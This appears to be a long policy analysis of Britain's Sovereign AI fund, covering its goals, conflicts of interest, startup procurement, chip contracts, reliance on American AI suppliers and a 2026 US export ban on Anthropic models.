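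The government will judge the fund on growing important AI companies and keeping them in Britain, attracting private capital, and strengthening the industry, alongside the usual controls on public money, according to the ministerial answer. Financial return is not among the stated objectives, although Wise said at the launch that every company "must have the potential to be a huge commercial success". With this many goals, officials will nearly always be able to point to one that is going well. Attracting private capital is the easiest to claim, because if the fund puts £10 million into a £500 million round, officials can say that £490 million came in alongside it. A fairer early test would count the rounds that closed only because the fund took part.

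### Whether the state should do this at all

According to the Anglofuturism account, some critics tell Wise that the state should stay out of venture capital, and others that £500 million is too small to matter. He thinks both are partly fair. On size, he said at the launch that a cheque from the fund could change the course of a company, and that he could introduce founders who needed more to the best investors in the world and give them "a hotline to the British Business Bank". This is a good answer for a company like Callosum, where a few million pounds might pay for another year of engineering. It hardly applies to Fractile, unless the Telegraph's figure is right.

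The most difficult objection for Wise is that public money will go to companies that could have raised it anyway, and he has supplied the best evidence for it. He told the Lords in 2024 that anyone who showed "any kind of competence in AI" would not, in most cases, struggle to raise money, and that the shortage was in ordinary business software, health, materials and infrastructure. Eighteen months later he was chairing a fund for AI companies. The fund invests only on commercial terms, which makes the problem worse, because private investors will usually want any deal attractive enough to pass its test.

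When investors have already offered a startup more money than it needs in a funding round, an extra £10 million from the state either pushes out a private investor or helps raise the price. Pushing out an investor does little harm if they put the money into another British startup. A higher price mainly benefits the founders and earlier shareholders, at the taxpayer's expense.

Research on earlier government funds gives some support to both sides. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) examined companies in 25 countries. Those with both state and private venture money raised more than those with private money alone, and much more than those with state money alone. They were also more likely to reach a successful exit, largely because they had raised more. Countries with more state venture capital also had more venture-backed companies, which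 suggests that public money mostly added to private money. Some of these results may be due to state funds joining rounds that were already attractive.

Canada had a worse experience. In *Crowding Out Private Equity*, Cumming and MacIntosh (2006) studied funds that used generous tax credits to raise money from ordinary savers. The subsidy let these funds outbid private investors, who earned lower returns and withdrew. Cumming and MacIntosh concluded that the programme may even have left Canada with less venture capital than it would otherwise have had.

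Sovereign AI looks more like the successful mixed model, since it pays market prices and invests alongside private investors. The research is a reason to keep its share of each round modest, and another reason to publish that share. The fund probably makes the most difference by providing compute. A company that has just raised $450 million can certainly rent a million GPU hours, but a young company such as Twig Bio, which uses AI to engineer microbes, may not be able to.

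A company the fund backs may not stay British, even if it succeeds. In a Lords debate in June, published as Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), one peer said that the real tragedy was losing companies to foreign funders and platforms once they were ready to grow. The minister replied by describing the government's wider plans for compute and procurement. The fund itself requires only that a company have a meaningful presence in Britain, which it can show through its founders, its leadership, its headquarters or a large share of its staff. A shareholder with 3% can't normally block a sale, and if an American company buys Agon, taxpayers will get little beyond their share of the price.

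### Conflicts of interest

Wise has remained a partner at Balderton, which looks for some of the same people as the fund. He told the Lords in 2024 that he spoke to many teams at DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, who were thinking of starting companies, and that Balderton had backed some of them. The fund supports Ineffable Intelligence and Cursive, two companies whose founders came from DeepMind.

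This overlap creates two risks. The fund might buy shares in a company that Balderton already owns, which would help Balderton by raising the price or keeping the company alive. Wise can deal with that by staying out of the decision. A founder might also show the fund confidential plans while Balderton is considering a rival. That is harder to deal with, because Wise would need to avoid reading the plans as well as stay out of the vote. No evidence has emerged that he has misused his position, and a chair who knew no founders would be of little use. But his exact part in decisions is hard to establish. The ministerial answer didn't explain it, the fund lists him under Sovereign AI's *The Investment Team*, and he told his launch audience that "we made a decision".

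The managing partner, Suzanne Ashman, has attracted more public criticism. She spent a decade investing at LocalGlobe and its sister fund Latitude before her appointment in May. In October 2026 the Citizens, a journalism and campaign group, reported that the fund had invested in companies her former firm had already backed. Siân Berry, a Green MP, had asked the government what it was doing about Ashman's previous roles and "personal connections". The government replied, according to Parallel Parliament, that she had been the strongest of more than 60 candidates in a five-stage competition for a Civil Service post.

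Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) adds that ministers had no say in the choice. Ashman takes no part in decisions that involve her personal or financial interests, under arrangements agreed with the department's most senior civil servant. The declaration is dated May, and an archived copy shows that it was public by 15 May, although The Citizens stated that it appeared only in October.

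The overlap that the Citizens reported does not prove wrongdoing. A firm that has spent years backing young British technology companies will have invested in many of those that a British AI fund later wants, and the fund announced its backing for Callosum and Ineffable Intelligence before Ashman's appointment. A breach would require that she still stood to gain from a company and took part in the decision to back it. The first is plausible for any former venture partner, since partners who leave often keep a share of the gains on investments they made. The public has only a general assurance that she steps aside from such decisions. The declaration lists neither her interests nor the decisions she has stepped aside from.

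The government has been more open before. When Ian Hogarth, a partner at the venture firm Plural, chaired what became the AI Safety Institute, the UK government published his directorships and the safeguards he had agreed. The fund could do the same for Wise and Ashman, and could state with each investment who had stepped aside, without revealing the price. This might show that the managing partner often has to recuse herself from decisions about the companies she knows best, which would be a drawback of hiring her, though not a scandal.

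The state has its own conflict of interest, because it now owns shares in companies it may have to restrain. In an announcement by Sovereign AI (2026), Joséphine Kant, the fund's head of ventures, praised Ineffable Intelligence for trying to build "a super learner" that discovers knowledge beyond what humans have given it. The Budget that enlarged the fund also gave £120 million to the AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models for danger, and £40 million to a unit for dealing with rogue AI systems. If the institute found an Ineffable model unsafe, the loss on the shares would be trivial for the Treasury, but the finding would be awkward for ministers who had presented the company as a national success. The institute should therefore be free to publish such a finding without their approval.

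## Buying from startups and depending on foreign technology

A government can also help a young company by becoming its customer. An order brings in money without the founders having to give up shares, and it shows other buyers that someone has trusted the product. Investors notice too, because a good prototype doesn't prove that anyone will pay for it. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) warned that without credible early customers many British companies "will struggle to move beyond prototype stage".

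Public bodies nevertheless tend to buy from large suppliers. If a hospital buys software from a startup that closes a year later, the hospital has to replace the software quickly and somebody has to explain the decision. Buyers protect themselves by asking for a minimum turnover, cash reserves and a record of similar work, but a startup can't get that record until someone gives it a contract. Large suppliers also employ people who write bids all year, while a company of ten may lose a month of its engineers' time bidding for a contract it probably won't win.

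Wise told the Communications and Digital Committee in 2024 that a handful of very large organisations had learned to navigate the procurement system, and that startups were often unwilling to try. Erin Platts had seen companies win contracts, meet their targets and still lose the contracts. She thought this was almost worse than never winning one, because private buyers then assume that something went wrong.

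### NASA and SpaceX

Wise's example of a better customer was NASA, which gave SpaceX its first deal in 2006. He said SpaceX was then barely three years old and, as far as he knew, had only a business plan. He doubted that such a company could get through procurement at the UK Space Agency, some of whose applications he had seen on the Industrial Development Advisory Board.

He slightly understated how far along SpaceX was. It was four years old and had already launched a rocket, although the rocket failed within a minute. The rest of the story supports his case. NASA used a special agreement outside its normal procurement rules and promised SpaceX up to $278 million, payable in instalments as it met agreed milestones. It made a similar deal with a second company, Rocketplane Kistler, for $207 million. When Kistler couldn't raise the private money it had promised, NASA ended the deal and lost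 the roughly $32 million it had already paid, about 15% of the total. SpaceX went on to carry NASA's cargo and astronauts.

NASA also urgently needed a new way to supply the space station because it was about to retire the Space Shuttle, so a company that succeeded could count on further orders. A British department that runs a pilot often has no such need and no budget to continue after the pilot ends.

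### The Procurement Act and the first contracts

Wise hoped that the Procurement Act would make some contracts smaller and push public bodies to look at smaller firms. Since the Act came into force in February 2025, public bodies have had to consider the barriers that small firms face and whether to split large contracts into lots. They can't demand audited accounts from companies that don't legally have to produce them, or require bidders to buy insurance before they have won the contract. They also have more freedom to design competitions in stages. They can still choose a large firm after considering small ones.

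The AI Opportunities Action Plan, published a month earlier, was closer to NASA's approach. Clifford wanted departments to scan for promising AI, pilot it quickly and expand what worked. Money for small pilots would be easy to get, with more controls on larger sums, and startups would be paid to build prototypes.

In August 2026, eighteen months after the Act took effect, ministers were still saying, in the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, that smaller companies were too often locked out of public contracts for lack of turnover, cash reserves or track record. Their answer was a procurement scheme run by Sovereign AI, in which companies build a working demonstration for a department, can receive some of the money upfront, and keep the intellectual property. The first four competitions covered NHS productivity, efficient computing,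 AI for defence, and the security of AI agents.

By December the scheme had grown to £180 million and had its first two winners, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). Arondite won £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces swap one supplier's AI model for another's without replacing the systems underneath. Doubleword won £2 million to give government access to open-weight models on British infrastructure for 18 months, and aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The two contracts are worth less than 3% of the scheme's total. A second round was due to open on 7 December, according to Wraight's *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* (2026).

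Neither winner was new to the public sector. The Royal Navy already used Arondite's platform and had recently given the company a multi-million-pound contract, and Doubleword had worked on Isambard-AI. Two contracts are too few to judge the scheme by, but they don't yet show that it can reach the kind of unknown company Wise was worried about. If a demonstration works, a department that wants to keep using the product will probably have to find the money in its own budget and run another procurement, where the company could again face the questions about turnover and cash.

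### Chips bought in advance

The government has made much larger promises to chip designers. A chip company spends heavily before its first sale, and its investors risk that the chip won't work, or that it will work but nobody will buy it. A government promise to buy chips in advance if they meet a required standard reduces the second risk but leaves the company with the first. The UK government (2025) made such a promise in a ministerial letter that November, offering to spend up to £100 million as a "first customer" on chips for public supercomputers.

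In June 2026 ministers raised the figure to £150 million and said they would award the money that summer. It was part of £400 million for specialised chips in a £750 million supercomputer for researchers. In December the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026) announced contracts worth £146.8 million, nearly 29 times what Arondite and Doubleword won between them. The contracts went to Fractile, Olix and Lumai, an Oxford company that computes with light.

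The Sovereign AI fund already owns shares in Fractile and Olix, so the state is both shareholder and customer. Private investors also introduce their companies to customers, and an order this large may do more for Fractile than the shares did. But officials deciding whether a chip is good enough will know that rejecting it would damage a company the state partly owns. If they accept a poor one, the researchers who use the supercomputer will have to work with it. The government is already paying to expand a laboratory that tests new AI hardware on realistic work, so publishing the laboratory's results before the state accepts delivery would be a cheap safeguard.

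### The charge that Britain favours American suppliers

The largest suppliers of AI and cloud computing to the British state are still American. In 2025 ministers signed non-binding agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Cloud to explore using their technology in public services. The Competition and Markets Authority found that year that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30% to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider annually. The hardware plan lists £28 billion of private investment in AI data centres, much of it from American companies.

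Critics argue that supporting startups without buying from them can deepen this dependence. Suppose the state funds a startup's research and gives it free compute, but government departments keep buying from Microsoft. The startup then has to find customers abroad or sell itself, quite possibly to one of the large suppliers. If one of them buys it, taxpayers will have funded the riskiest years of a product that a foreign company owns. Meanwhile, the departments find it harder to switch suppliers each year as they build up data and train staff on Microsoft's products.

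Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding* makes the narrower criticism that the hardware plan doesn't require the government to buy its chips from British-based companies, and that foreign owners control several prominent British chip firms. The first £146.8 million went to British companies, but the remaining £250 million may not.

The government's case for the American deals rests partly on jobs. In a November 2025 letter, it counted over £350 million of new investment by seven major AI companies and around a thousand jobs. Wise similarly told the Lords that foreign companies which do research in Britain train people who later take their skills elsewhere. This is a good argument for laboratories but a weaker one for data centres, which employ few people once they are running. Ministers also want access to the best technology, and a hospital that waited for a British model as good as the American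 ones could wait for years.

Departments could buy American models now and still limit their dependence, provided they can switch away from them cheaply. Arondite's contract is useful for this reason, whether or not it benefits the company.

### Three levels of sovereignty

In Anglofuturism's summary, Wise divides AI sovereignty into three levels. The minimum is resilience, which means that nobody can turn off Britain's chips overnight. This requires only "three or four suppliers", in the hosts' words, not British chips. Economic sovereignty means that Britain and ordinary Britons get some of the gains. Full sovereignty means a British flag on the building, with legal and regulatory alignment with the British state.

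Wise objects to owning every part of the technology on practical grounds. He says that doing everything in Britain would "make Bletchley Park look like a weekend crossword", and that a single token, the fragment of text a language model produces at each step, draws on something like 35 countries. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Americans and Chinese are spending enormous sums trying to copy them. Even ARM, the Cambridge chip designer he considers the best in the world, can't make a chip alone.

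Few serious analysts disagree with him about this. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (2026) defines AI sovereignty as a range of strategies for making independent decisions, explicitly not as self-sufficiency. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* uses the term "AI agency" instead, and predicts that countries will combine assured access to foreign models with some domestic capacity in case they lose that access.

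Wise's account of resilience contains two ideas. The first is that having several suppliers protects Britain because it can switch if one stops. The second is that sovereignty is "having enough power to mean no one can turn you off". This power protects Britain because others would suffer if they tried to cut it off. Ministers lean towards the second idea. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister told the Lords that Britain should develop technologies "that no one else can do without", and named AI hardware as one of the most promising.

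ASML is a discouraging precedent. It gives the Netherlands as much leverage as any country has in the chip industry, but the United States still pressed the Dutch into stopping sales of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines to China. The American parts in those machines helped the United States do this. Fractile and Olix would have to become very successful before they gave Britain even as much leverage as the Dutch have.

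Switching suppliers is more realistic, but the ability to switch matters more for some parts of the technology than for others. The chips already in Bristol would keep working for years if foreign suppliers stopped selling chips to Britain, but British users would lose a model that runs on a foreign supplier's computers the same day the supplier cut it off.

### DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. According to Anglofuturism, Wise doesn't think the sale was simply a loss for Britain, though many people there regard it as a great one. His reasons are that the team stayed and paid income tax in Britain, and that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent billions building the laboratory there. He told the Lords it was unclear whether DeepMind would have had the resources to build up its talent without Google. He also said that many former staff may now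 work at Wayve.

DeepMind's accounts support Wise's point about money. The company lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year. The 2019 loss was larger than Balderton's whole fund in 2016, so no British venture firm could have covered losses like that.

But his own account of venture capital is an argument against the sale. If a few large successes determine an investor's returns, selling one early is among the most expensive mistakes an investor can make, and DeepMind was three years old when it was sold. Britain still gets the wages and the taxes on them, as it would from any research laboratory of that size, but the growth in DeepMind's value has gone to Alphabet's shareholders. The Sovereign AI fund has since used taxpayers' money to buy a small stake, at the market price, in Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet created out of DeepMind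 in 2021.

DeepMind might also have taken Google's money without giving up control. Microsoft later invested over $13 billion in OpenAI without buying the whole company. Nobody was offering laboratories deals like that in 2014, so the comparison is more useful as a guide for the next DeepMind than as a criticism of DeepMind's founders.

The sale attracted little scrutiny at the time. Wise recalled a radio discussion in which Kraft's takeover of the chocolate maker Cadbury received far more. He thought the two had happened in the same week, but Kraft bought Cadbury four years earlier. Since 2022 ministers have had the power to block foreign takeovers of AI companies on national security grounds. Alex Kendall told the Lords that approval for Wayve's foreign investment took three or four months, which he considered slow but probably sensible.

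### Nineteen days in June

Anthropic released two versions of its strongest model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On Friday 12 June the American government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from both, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. One peer told the Lords that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

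The US government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day after a 19-day absence.

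Britain had asked for an exemption, but a source close to the president put the odds at "zero chance", according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Britain's AI Security Institute had been one of a handful of organisations to test both models before their release, but that close relationship did not secure an exemption.

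The immediate damage was probably small for most British users. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have depended on it yet, and older models from Anthropic and its rivals still worked. Cyber defenders lost more. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered defenders working for America's international partners, who had been using the model to find weaknesses before attackers did.

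The legal precedent matters more than the 19 days. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely was not an export, and published three opinions confirming this between 2009 and 2014. In June, while Congress was still considering a bill to give it that power, the department treated remote use of a model as an export that needs a licence. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued. If the department's reading stands, the department could apply the same rule to other American AI services.

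OpenAI was also affected. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the US government had asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A British department that had sensibly signed up with both companies could have been without the newest model from either.

This is a serious problem for the idea that three or four suppliers are enough. If each of four suppliers had an independent 5% chance of cutting Britain off in a given year, the chance of all four doing so in the same year would be 0.05 to the power of 4, or 1 in 160,000. But if all four were American, and there were a 2% chance of Washington ordering them all to stop, the chance of losing all four would be at least 1 in 50, and adding a fifth American supplier would not bring it below that.

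Using several American suppliers would protect Britain against a bankruptcy, a price rise or a technical failure, but it would not meet Wise's standard that no one can turn Britain off. He told Anglofuturism that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had been treated in Britain for a cough and "is not going to turn the chips off". A supplier's goodwill may not be enough, since Anthropic turned off Fable without wanting to. An order like June's, addressed to Google, could also stop DeepMind's British staff from using models they had helped to build.

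One response is to get closer to Washington. Chatham House argues that for many middle powers the most coherent strategy is to align fully with either the United States or China in exchange for guaranteed access. The United States has made a similar offer. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, by consensusdrift, recounts that in February 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told governments they could adopt American technology and have sovereign models "under your control". Four months later, the Commerce Department showed that customers have little control over a model that runs on someone else's computers.

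No foreign government can overnight withdraw a copy of an open-weight model that is on a British machine. This makes Doubleword's £2 million contract more relevant to Wise's idea of resilience than its size suggests. But many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords that Britain shouldn't rely on those either. He proposed that the institute lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". Companies are also trying to build British models. Thoughtworks' *Sovereign AI addresses wrong dependency* describes Lumen Sovereign, a model trained and hosted in Britain by a coalition around Cosine, one of the startups the fund gave compute to.

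A model trained for millions of pounds will not match Fable, and Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug?* concluded that no domestically available model did. But a weaker model would be good enough for much government work during a suspension, such as summarising letters or sorting applications. Britain could then meet Wise's standard if it counted all its American-hosted models as one supplier and kept at least two alternatives that it could run itself. Cyber defence would still be exposed, because attackers may have a stronger model than the one Britain has in reserve.
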